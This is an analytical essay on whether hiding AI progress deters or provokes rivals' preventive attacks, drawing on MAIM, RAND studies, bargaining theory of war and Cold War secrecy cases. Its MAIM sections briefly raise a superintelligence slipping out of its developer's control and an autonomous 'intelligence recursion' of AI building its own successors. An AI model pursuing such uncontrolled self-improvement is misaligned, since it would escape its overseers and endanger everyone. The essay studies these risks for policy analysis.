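# Hiding AI progress to avoid provoking rivals, and its effect on the risk of attack

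## What does it mean to hide AI progress, and what shock is it meant to prevent?

Hiding AI progress means keeping a rival from learning that a capability exists, how strong it is, or how fast it is improving. Governments and companies have many reasons to do this, including fear of attack. A country far ahead in AI may expect that a rival who saw its lead would use sabotage, a cyberattack, an embargo or a military strike to stop the lead from growing. It may then decide that it is safest to reveal as little as possible.

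The fear depends on what some people expect AI to become. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary by author. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all of them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that some people expect the first country to reach AGI to attain global dominance. Strategists use the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares a nation with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program"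 to reach AGI, a reference to the secret American effort that built the atomic bomb. Experts disagree about whether AI could give a country such an advantage, but a rival government could fear the possibility without being certain of it.

### What can be hidden, and from whom

A developer can hide a capability's existence, its level or its speed of improvement, and may hide one while the other two are visible. If it hides the existence, a rival doesn't know that there is a model or a project. If it hides the level, the rival knows about the project but not how well its systems perform. If it hides the speed, the rival may have a fair idea of what a laboratory's best model can do this month but not know that the laboratory has begun using that model to build the next one, so the gap will widen faster than it did last year. Speed may matter most to a state that is considering an attack, because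 the state is worried about where it will stand later.

The level of AI capability is hard to judge even when nobody hides it. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and they describe current assessments of what it can do as imprecise and often inaccurate. Concealment adds to this uncertainty.

A developer may hide AI progress from a foreign state, a competing firm, or its own government and public, and each could respond differently if it knew. A foreign state can attack. A competing firm can copy the work, hire away the staff, or rush out its own product. The developer's government can regulate the work, take it over or defend it, and the public can press for any of these. A company might brief its government in full and tell nobody else, or it might keep its government uninformed too. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes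 how one US federal proposal could leave officials uninformed. They could request code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but they would first have to know which companies to investigate, and they would have no sign of a system that never leaves the company. A government that doesn't know about the work can't protect it or give a foreign rival an accurate account of it.

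### Internal deployment, secret projects and trade secrets

AI progress can be hidden in two main ways. The more familiar is internal deployment, in which the company or agency that built a model uses it without releasing it to the public. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues expect the most advanced future systems to be used first inside the companies that develop them. Internal deployment may be temporary or permanent (Pistillo, *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, 2025). OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. More recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7, also seem to have been deployed internally before release. The uses of such models range from helping the legal or personnel department to designing and training their own successors.

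An outsider who tests only the public product can misjudge a company's capabilities, because the company may have a newer model or run its models differently internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* gives the example of "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and notes that an internal research system might execute code on company servers where a public chatbot cannot. Internal deployment conceals progress only while outsiders don't know about it or can't tell how good the model is. Companies test models on their own staff for the same reasons that any manufacturer tests a product, and some report it afterwards, as OpenAI did with GPT-4's six months of internal testing.

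The other form is a secret government project, a classified programme that a state runs itself or takes over from companies. The usual template is the Manhattan Project, which consumed 0.4% of US GDP according to Hendrycks and colleagues. A company that keeps a model secret usually means to sell it, or something built with it, eventually, and the sale ends the secrecy, but a classified project has no such natural end. The security it needs would also probably require extreme centralisation, and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) warns that this would leave a state's AI development more exposed to a single military attack.

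Hiding AI progress differs from ordinary commercial confidentiality, although the two can look the same from outside. A firm with trade secrets hides its methods (its training data, algorithms and model weights) to prevent imitation, but advertises its results because customers and investors pay for them. A state or laboratory that conceals its progress hides the results too, because they might alarm a rival into trying to stop it. A foreign intelligence officer who notices that a laboratory has gone quiet cannot tell why from the silence alone. The laboratory may be protecting trade secrets, finishing its safety tests, or hiding something very powerful.

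### Preventive action and pre-emption

Hiding AI progress is supposed to avert what scholars of war call preventive action, which is sabotage, cyberattack, embargo or military strike meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Karl Mueller applies the idea to AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, a volume from the research organisation RAND. The possible targets he lists include laboratories, chip foundries, data centres, power supplies and the models themselves, as well as researchers and investors. The means range from missile strikes to sabotage so subtle that the victim may never learn who did it. Mueller excludes the "tools of normal peaceful competition". An embargo can be either, and counts as preventive action when its purpose is to halt a rival's development rather than to win a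 market.

A state pre-empts when it believes that an enemy is about to attack and expects to do better by striking first. *Striking First* (2006), an earlier RAND study by Mueller and others, contrasts this with preventive attack, in which a state wants to fight sooner rather than later. Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 is the standard case of pre-emption. Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor in Iraq and the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 were preventive. International law accepts genuine pre-emption as self-defence but usually does not accept prevention.

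Many writers blur "preemptive" and "preventive". The US National Security Strategy of 2002 used "preemptive" for both, and a post on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, warns of "pre-emptive war" before one state develops superintelligence, which would mostly count as preventive under this distinction. The difference matters for concealment because the two kinds of attacker need different evidence. Someone considering pre-emption looks for signs of an imminent assault, such as troops on the move, while prevention requires predicting what the other side will be able to do, and will want to do, some years from now. Hidden progress distorts that prediction.

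### Why a state might choose to attack

War is costly, so two states that foresee its likely result should both gain by settling on similar terms without fighting. The central puzzle in Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) is why they sometimes fight anyway. Suppose that one side has a 60% chance of winning everything in dispute and that fighting would cost each side the equivalent of 10% of it. Any split that gives the stronger side between 50% and 70% then leaves both better off than war. Fearon gave two explanations that he found convincing for why states sometimes miss such a bargain.

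One is private information, which is what one side knows about its own strength or aims and the other does not. States cannot just pool what they know, because each has reasons to mislead. A state may exaggerate its strength to win better terms, or hide it to protect a plan of attack or avoid exposing a weakness. Fearon's example is the war of 1904 between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders were almost sure they would win and refused any real compromise. The Japanese chief of staff, who had far better intelligence and knew his own reformed army better, thought Japan had an even chance of winning. Japan could not correct the Russian estimate, because Russia would not have believed a bare announcement, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have made winning harder.

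The other is the commitment problem, a state's inability to promise credibly that it will not exploit the greater power it is about to gain. Here nobody needs to be mistaken about anything. The declining side attacks because it dreads the terms it will have to accept once its rival has grown, and no court or police force can hold the rival to a promise of moderation. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the trouble comes from shifts in power that are both large and rapid. In his simplest case, where both states care a great deal about the future, the declining state prefers to fight if

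Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the coming rise in the rival's chance of victory and d is the share of the prize that a war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough. The condition turns on the size of the coming change rather than on who is stronger today, which is why the speed of AI progress may be more provocative than its level.

A security dilemma arises when steps that make one state safer make others feel less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gave the example of the British navy. Britain needed it to keep its shipping lanes open, but it unavoidably threatened any other country with a coast, colonies or overseas trade. Secrecy around an AI project can have the same effect, because it shields the project from attack but is also what a state would want if it were preparing to dominate everyone else. Fearon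 doubted that the dilemma alone explains war, since it leaves open why the frightened parties cannot strike a deal, but it does explain why a purely defensive step can make the other side more frightened.

### The hazard of a shock

A shock is a sudden event, here preventive action by a rival, that interrupts AI development. Its hazard, written λ, is the chance per unit of time that the shock happens, given that it has not happened yet. Over a very short interval dt the chance of escaping is 1 − λ dt. To get through a long period a project must escape in every one of these intervals, so the chances multiply, and as the intervals shrink the product becomes

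S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ λ(t) dt),

where S(T) is the probability of reaching time T without a shock. Take a constant hazard of 0.4% a month, a number chosen for illustration and not an estimate. Over 24 months it adds up to 0.096. The chance of getting through is exp(−0.096), or about 91%, which leaves about a 9% chance of a shock. A hazard that climbs steadily from 0.2% to 0.6% a month over the same two years gives the same result, since only the accumulated total counts.

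Forecasts of AI progress often leave this term out. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts put the chance of AI outperforming people on nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50%, assuming that science continues undisrupted. That assumption is reasonable for a survey question, but a prediction of what will actually happen has to account for disruptions. Suppose that a laboratory has a 50% chance of reaching some milestone two years from now if nobody interferes, and that a shock before then would rule it out. With the hazard above, the chance falls to about 45%. This correction assumes that shocks are equally likely whether progress is fast or slow. If rivals are more likely to attack when progress is fast, the fastest scenarios in a forecast need the largest discount.

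The risk of a preventive attack depends on what leaders believe, because somebody has to decide to attack. Mueller argues that for deterrence, the actual rate of progress toward AGI matters less than what decision-makers believe about it. Decades earlier, Jervis had made the general point that leaders act on the vulnerability they feel, which may differ from the real one. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that the mere perception that an adversary is months from AGI could destabilise the international order, with rivals acting on rumour. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), several Manhattan Project scientists came to think that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had driven much of their own incautious haste.

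The hazard also depends on what rivals believe about the leader's intentions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that a rival might hold back from preventive war if it merely became more confident that the leader would not trample it. The hazard can therefore be higher for a modest project that rivals take for a bid for world power than for a formidable one that nobody has noticed.

This is why concealment can either reduce or increase the risk of attack. In the commitment problem, the declining side attacks because it sees a shift in power coming, so a leader who hides the shift removes the provocation. When the danger comes from private information, hiding progress also hides any evidence that might have shown the project was slower, weaker or more restrained than the rival feared. Mueller lists concealment among the ways to protect an AI programme and transparency among the ways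 to reassure potential attackers. A leader who hides everything gives up that reassurance in exchange for protection, usually without knowing whether the rival would have seen signs of a coming shift in power or evidence that its fears were exaggerated.

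## Could visible AI progress provoke an attack?

Hiding AI progress gives up the chance to reassure a rival, so it is worth doing only if seeing the progress might provoke the rival to attack. The best-known argument that it might is in *Superintelligence Strategy*, where Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a condition they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name plays on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Under MAIM, no state dares to make an outright bid for dominance through AI, because its rivals would sabotage the attempt.

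### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The argument that visible progress could provoke an attack rests on rivals' fear for their survival. A state that alone had superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than others could counter them, and might even find a way around nuclear deterrence. If it lost control of the system, the system could endanger everyone, including the state's allies. A rival therefore has reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or fails. Promises of good behaviour don't remove that fear. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, point out that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

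They also think sabotage would be fairly easy at present. The most advanced AI development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that a developer cannot easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories is lax. The supply chains for the best chips are fragile enough that a powerful state could block them for months or years. A laboratory could fix these weaknesses, but this would take time and effort that it would rather put into staying ahead.

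Sabotage under MAIM would escalate in steps. A rival would first spy on the developer's AI work and prepare cyberattacks on its data centres, which intelligence agencies and military cyber units need little excuse to do. It could then covertly degrade a training run, the long computation that produces a model, and finally damage the infrastructure physically. Each step also signals that the rival is alarmed and willing to go further, which gives the developer a chance to change course. If the developer hardens its facilities and refuses to negotiate, the rival will read that as proof of hostile aims. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a country with a weak AI programme might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting the leader's work or stealing its models.

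MAIM is both a forecast and a recommendation, and Wildeford complains in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that its proponents don't make clear which they intend. The forecast matters more to a leader deciding what to hide. If rivals would sabotage a visible bid for dominance, the leader has a reason to hide it, whether or not MAIM is good policy.

Any forecast of an attack depends on what rivals can observe. Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research and development, as opposed to people doing research with AI's help. A rival that wanted to stop one would have to know where the project was, that AI systems had taken over the research, and roughly how much time was left before it produced results. A large data centre is hard to miss, but it looks the same from outside whether people or models are directing the experiments.

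Hendrycks and Khoja propose narrowing this gap with espionage and, eventually, agreed checks such as verifying the location of chips and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* argues that the red lines, the thresholds that would trigger sabotage, are unclear and impossible to monitor. MAIM works best when each side can see and reach the other's projects, so a state that hides its progress undermines it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a race between opaque, heavily hardened projects to bring "panic and uncontrolled escalation".

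### The reply from RAND

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) was RAND's first detailed reply, published within weeks. Mazarr has since restated its main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The first is that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. He expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", unevenly across different fields, so that no single month would stand out as the last chance to act. The second is that intelligence about the other side's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war. The third is that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

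The dispute over targets is partly about what the attacker wants. Destroying a country's whole AI sector might well require hundreds of strikes, while a single well-placed piece of malicious code or the loss of a power supply might be enough to delay one training run. The RAND objection is therefore strong against attempts to destroy the sector and weaker against attempts to delay a run, although a delay of a few months may not be worth the risk to a state that believes its survival is at stake. The objection also becomes stronger as developers spread the most advanced work beyond a few very large sites.

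The RAND researchers also doubt that the threat would deter anyone. As Hendrycks and Khoja report the argument, a state that gives up its programme under threat loses what it would lose in an attack, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid one. Mazarr adds that a state which reaches superintelligence before it is attacked could then prevent the attack. Both points give the leading state a reason to hide its progress, since it has to do so only until it is too strong to stop. But a rival can follow the same reasoning, which gives it a motive to attack early, on poor evidence. Mazarr and his colleagues feared that mutual scrutiny "verging on paranoia" would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

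Hendrycks and Khoja answer much of this. They say that a fleet of AI systems engineering its own successors without human help is a clear enough trigger, and that deterrence can work without exact thresholds. American generals, for example, have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has shown interest in testing the limit. In reply to the objection that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond, Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years. Wildeford and his co-author Oscar Delaney had also doubted that one state could gain a decisive lead when the United States and China were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated research could turn a gap of months into a very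 large one.

The cyberattack analogy is weaker than it looks, because a rival watching for an intelligence recursion may see nothing. The victim of a successful attack on its power grid knows that something has happened, even if it isn't sure who did it. MAIM without verification has neither a conspicuous event, which would allow for a vague threshold, nor a sharp threshold with inspectors on site, which would allow for an event that is hard to see.

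Hendrycks and Khoja concede that poor visibility and the chance of a sudden breakthrough could push states toward early or miscalculated escalation. They object only that this problem isn't specific to MAIM, since any race to superintelligence would have it. Both sides therefore agree that a rival may attack either because of the AI progress it sees or because it cannot see that progress clearly.

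### When an attack is most likely

RAND also published the fullest attempt to identify which conditions favour an attack. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) works through three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is relatively more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both findings, though the second now refers to preventive attacks instead of preventive war.

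Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research, quotes the four variables in their framework:

- the characteristics of the expected shift in the balance of power;
- how effective the available preventive strategies are;
- what those strategies would cost;
- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems, including conflict in the form of excessive demands once the rival is stronger.

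The danger of an attack is greatest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's lead to last. The danger is lower if armies and industries take years to absorb each advance, because a state that is behind then has time to catch up and less reason to gamble on an attack. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, which make an attack less effective and more expensive.

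If a state that already has AGI is the likelier attacker, as the finding about monopolies suggests, the follower has at least as much reason to hide its progress as the leader does, particularly when it is about to catch up. A follower that announces a breakthrough may be alerting the only country with the means and the motive to stop it. Most discussion of concealment instead assumes that the leader hides its progress from a frightened follower.

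### A worked example

In an illustrative case where the two sides cannot bargain, a rival holds half of what is at stake and will keep only 20% if the leader makes its breakthrough. If the rival attacks now, it has a 45% chance of winning everything and loses the equivalent of 15% in the fighting either way, so war is worth 45% − 15% = 30% to it.

A rival that is sure of the breakthrough attacks, because 30% is better than 20%. A rival that is sure there will be no breakthrough keeps its half and stays at peace. Usually it is unsure. If π is the probability that it gives to the breakthrough, waiting is worth

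0.5(1 − π) + 0.2π = 0.5 − 0.3π.

The rival attacks when waiting is worth less than 30%, which happens when its probability estimate, π, is above two thirds. At an estimate of 50%, waiting is worth 35% and the rival holds back. If a public demonstration then raises its estimate to 80%, waiting is worth only 26% and it attacks. Concealment would have avoided this war. But a rival whose suspicions had already put its estimate at 80% would hold back if it saw convincing evidence that lowered the estimate to 50%. Much therefore depends on how a rival estimates π when it cannot see the other side's progress.

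The two-thirds threshold is a product of the numbers chosen, and it moves a good deal when they change. In general it is

π* = (s − w) / (s − k),

where s is what the rival expects to hold if there is no breakthrough, k is what it would keep after one, and w is the value of attacking now. If w is below k, even a rival that is certain of the breakthrough prefers to wait. Each row below alters one feature of the original case.

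| Change to the example | Value of attacking | Rival attacks if its probability of a breakthrough exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 67% |
| The leader would take everything | 30% | 40% |
| The attack costs 5% instead of 15% | 40% | 33% |
| The attack has a 30% chance of success instead of 45% | 15% | Never attacks |
| Conflict seems likely anyway, so peace without a breakthrough is worth 40% instead of 50% | 30% | 50% |

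The cost of an attack strongly affects whether a state will launch it, so the low probability of war offers less reassurance about cheaper attacks. Mueller notes in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that almost everything in conventional warfare is expensive, but that some attacks on AI targets would require very little. When an attack is nearly free, a state has little reason to refrain even if it will probably fail. A government that would never launch missiles over a suspicion with a one-in-three chance of being right might well use malicious code.

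Under the same formula, a monopolist could become the likelier attacker. Suppose that a state with AGI holds 80% of the stakes and would keep 50% once its rival caught up. Its advantage gives it an 85% chance of winning a war, with the same 15% loss from fighting. Attacking is worth 70%, so the threshold is only one third. The monopolist has less to lose from the coming change than a state facing ruin, but it is much more likely to win.

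The example treats the attack as one decision, but a rival could wait a month and look again. It also assumes that a successful attack settles the contest permanently, when sabotage may only delay the leader. Finally, it rules out a deal in which the leader promises the rival at least 30% after the breakthrough, though the commitment problem would make that promise hard to trust.

### Nuclear weapons and the limits of AGI

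These arguments assume that the leader's breakthrough would badly harm its rivals. Fearon doubts this for rivals that have nuclear weapons. In his 2025 chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI is unlikely to undo what he calls the nuclear revolution. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, and no reliable defence exists. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. An economic boom from AGI would not make such a country any easier to conquer.

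A state with AGI could escape this condition only with a first strike that disarmed its opponent or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks both unlikely. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. The defender could add decoys, randomise its movements so that no intelligence could predict them, or disconnect its command systems from outside networks more thoroughly than it does now. Even a perfect missile shield would leave other routes of attack, such as smuggled bombs or weapons hidden on the seabed. Russia began work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, without help from AGI, apparently in part as a response to American missile defence.

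He allows for exceptions. AGI might help a state seize or hold territory that its opponent would not risk nuclear war over, and better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. If a first strike became more likely to succeed, that could set off an arms race, or make a crisis more dangerous because each side would fear that the other would strike first. A technology that could control the minds of enemy leaders would defeat his argument, though he considers this fanciful. He is also wary of debates in which AGI may have any power that someone can imagine, because if every threat is admissible, the only rational policy is to destroy all AGI work everywhere at once.

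Fearon's argument implies that, in the worked example, a nuclear-armed rival would keep a larger share after the breakthrough. If that share is above 30%, the rival never gains by attacking. Nuclear weapons also protect the leader, because a missile strike on a nuclear power's data centres could provoke terrible retaliation. They are less effective at deterring sabotage that the victim cannot trace or that is too minor to justify a nuclear threat. If Fearon is right, the danger between nuclear powers should lie mainly at the lower end of MAIM's escalation ladder.

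Hendrycks and Khoja think that sole possession of superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether, mainly because its owner could develop and field new weapons faster than anyone could respond. Fearon answers that turning ideas into working weapons still requires factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree with one another. His point about testing seems the hardest to rebut, because a leader considering a disarming strike would need to be almost certain that it would work, and faster research alone doesn't provide that certainty.

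A frightened rival may act on a modest chance that its deterrent is about to fail, even while the leader judges a first strike far too risky to attempt. The volume's editors conclude from Mueller's chapter that a disarming strike may be technically infeasible, but the fear that a rival is close to achieving one could still motivate preventive action. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that a state in this position may feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first". Fearon's argument reduces the risk only to the extent that the people who would order an attack accept it.

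### What leaders seem to believe

Some arguments for racing to build AI make rivals more likely to fear the leader's progress. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) trace the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that whoever reaches AGI first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that the assumptions used to justify racing, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first, also imply a higher risk of war between great powers. A government that tells its own legislature the winner will take everything will find it hard to convince rivals that they have nothing to fear.

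There is less sign that governments are acting on this belief. Mazarr writes that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. He adds that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives as one reason not to expect a Chinese attack that influential people in China are more often sceptical that large language models will scale to superintelligence. It also describes China as a capable intelligence power that will watch American work closely, and expects American security to be too weak to prevent this. On this account, China would hold back because it doubts the importance of what it sees, and a sufficiently impressive result could remove that doubt.

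Mueller suggests another reason China might hold back: it may prefer to be a "fast follower", letting American companies do the expensive pioneering work, collecting the results through espionage and then putting them to better use. Sabotage would damage work that China hoped to use. Concealment could weaken this reason for restraint, because a follower that can no longer see or copy the leader's work gains little from its continued success and may be more willing to sabotage it.

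The most recent of these assessments is *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and examines how competition between the United States and China would change. Its view of Chinese intentions is close to Mazarr's. In its account, AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide the Chinese AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and perhaps never will. AGI also would not bring dominance automatically, because its owner would have to apply it to particular valuable tasks at a reasonable cost, which would sometimes prove unworkable. If so, a rival would still have time to respond after AGI arrived, and less reason to attack beforehand.

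The report divides the future into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it and the other does not, and both have it. Policymakers would face different choices in each phase, but the phases could blur together if the emergence of AGI is "neither discrete nor observable". This creates a problem for the attacker in particular. Burdette and Demelash's relatively dangerous case, in which a state fights to preserve its monopoly, belongs to the third phase, but a state might not know that it was in that phase or that the fourth was about to begin. It could miss the moment for an attack, wrongly decide that the moment had come, or attack early because it did not expect to recognise the moment at all.

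The United States is also a potential attacker. CNAS advises American policymakers to get better at tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems, and to run an exercise testing "when and how" the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China develops it first. CNAS wants diplomatic channels on AI as well, and notes that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to arrange further talks. A Chinese official reading this advice would have some reason to think that visible success could be dangerous, even though an exercise is not a plan to attack.

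### Attacks that have nothing to do with AI progress

Data centres can also become targets in a war that started over something else. Iran reportedly struck data centres in the Gulf in March 2026 as part of a wider war. That would show that a state can hit data centres, but it is not evidence that AI progress provoked anyone. Mueller anticipated such cases in his chapter, noting that in a war over Taiwan, China or the United States might attack the other's AI sector to coerce it or to weaken its economy and armed forces.

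Hiding how capable AI models are gives little protection against an enemy that wants to damage the economy. Such an enemy will hit a data centre because it is valuable and within range, whether or not the models inside it are close to superintelligence. Hiding where the models run, or spreading them over more sites, might protect them much more.

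## How much AI progress is kept from view today, and why?

A leader in AI that fears an attack has a reason to hide its progress. It also has reasons to show it, since companies need investors and staff, and governments want allies and enemies to take them seriously. Political scientists have studied the same choice about weapons, and their work helps predict which parts of AI progress a developer would hide.

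### Which capabilities states hide

Some military capabilities stop working once the enemy knows about them. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) calls these "clandestine capabilities". For example, a technique that disables missiles through a flaw in their electronics may stop working if the enemy learns of it and fixes the flaw, whereas a new tank still works after the enemy learns of it. During the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept quiet about it. A spy ring eventually told the Soviets, and the United States needed years to recover even part of what it lost.

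A hidden capability deters nobody, however. The title of the essay comes from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a Soviet doomsday machine fails to prevent a war because the Soviets haven't told anyone it exists. A state could announce such a capability without proving it, but its enemy might well not believe it. Proof would be more convincing, but might also show the enemy how to respond.

Most earlier scholars thought that states had little to gain from revealing secret capabilities. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2019/20), Green and Long argue that revealing them can help a state in a long peacetime competition, depending on how unique the capability is and how well the adversary could respond. In their view, a state should hide a capability that it couldn't replace and the enemy could easily counter. It can risk revealing one that it could replace, especially if the enemy would be slow to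 adapt.

Two Cold War examples in *Conceal or Reveal?* illustrate the rule. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a programme called CANOPY WING for interfering with Soviet military command systems. The Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily, so the Americans gave no hint of it. In 1983, after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence communications, to expose Soviet lies about the incident. The interception method was useful but hardly unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul. The paper's main evidence is a long case study of Cold War antisubmarine warfare, which supports the rule but cannot show how often states follow it.

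The rule applies differently to different parts of AI progress. Under it, a developer should hide a training method that a rival could copy in a few weeks, but a test score gives the rival almost nothing to copy. Green and Long have technical countermeasures in mind, however. If a leader instead fears sabotage or a missile strike, revealing a test score may also be dangerous, because it could persuade the rival that there is something worth attacking.

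A developer can also show what a system does while hiding how it works. The United States did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, when it apparently let the Soviets learn that the technology was real while feeding them false details. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth. In *Article Review 145*, a review of *Conceal or Reveal?*, Holmes (2020) argues that states should usually look for this kind of compromise instead of treating disclosure as all or nothing. He adds that under complete secrecy, people may use a weapon badly because they cannot practise with it in realistic conditions.

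### Feigning weakness

A state may also hide its strength to fight better. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2010) begins with the Korean War. In autumn 1950, American leaders had to judge whether China would intervene if United Nations forces advanced through North Korea. They saw few signs of preparation and concluded that it probably would not. In late November, the American command estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 UN troops. China had in fact moved more than 300,000 soldiers into the country. They marched by mountain roads and hid during the day, and officers could shoot any man who moved while aircraft were overhead. The Chinese counterattack shattered the UN offensive.

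China hid the army even though an open deployment might have persuaded the Americans to stop the advance. Deploying openly would also have exposed the troops to American air power and given the UN command time to prepare, which would have left China worse off if deterrence failed.

Slantchev turns this dilemma into a model. One state, which knows whether it is strong or weak, demands a share of what is in dispute. If the other state refuses, they go to war, but it first decides whether to pay for extra arms. It arms if its estimate of the probability that its opponent is strong exceeds

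q* = (k − Δw) / (Δs − Δw),

where k is the cost of arming, Δw is the amount by which arming reduces a weak opponent's chance of victory, and Δs is the same reduction for a strong opponent. Suppose that arming costs 10% of the prize. It cuts a weak opponent's chance of winning from 40% to 35%, and a strong opponent's from 70% to 50%. The threshold is then (10 − 5) / (20 − 5), or one third. A strong state that keeps the estimate below one third will face an unprepared enemy and win 70% of the time instead of 50%.

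A strong state therefore has some reason to make the modest demand that a weak one would make. It gives up the chance of better terms in the negotiation but gains the advantage of surprise if there is a war. In equilibrium, strong states sometimes do this, so a state that makes no show of strength is not necessarily weak. Slantchev adds that democracies may be at a disadvantage in a crisis, because open political debate makes their leaders' resolve harder to hide.

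An AI leader would hide its progress to avoid an attack, but in Korea the lack of visible strength encouraged the Americans to advance and made a larger war more likely. Hiding strength reduces the risk of war when a rival would attack out of fear, but increases it when the rival would hold back only if it knew how strong its opponent was.

### Reasons to advertise

Most AI developers are companies, which need to convince people that they are doing well in order to raise money or hire researchers. Governments have similar reasons to look strong. Holmes points out that allies and the public tend to side with likely winners, so a state can gain from impressive weapons even if it never uses them. Appearances can also mislead. Soviet warships in the late Cold War carried their missiles and guns on deck, in plain view. American ships had far superior technology but looked less formidable because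 their weapons were inside the hull.

AI companies advertise even the progress that might alarm a rival most, such as their use of AI in their own research. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) describes figures that OpenAI published on this in September 2026. OpenAI said that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out a well-defined task that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work.

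Warnings can have the same effect as advertising. In 2026 Anthropic told the public that its Mythos model was good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported a complaint from the investor David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers. Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Sacks granted that there was some truth in the warning. A foreign government would also have struggled to decide how much of it was publicity.

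### A prediction of secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the *AI 2027* scenario, expects the reasons for secrecy to outweigh the reasons for openness as AI approaches human ability. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures, 2025), he predicts that by default a company will keep AGI secret for some months. Only its leaders, its security staff and a few research teams would know what the newest systems could do, while the company used those systems to automate its research and build stronger ones.

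He says leaders would do this because they would fear a public backlash and competitors racing harder to catch up. Privately, they might also fear being shut down or slowed. They would have enemies at home and abroad and would prefer that none of them knew. He compares this with the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding.

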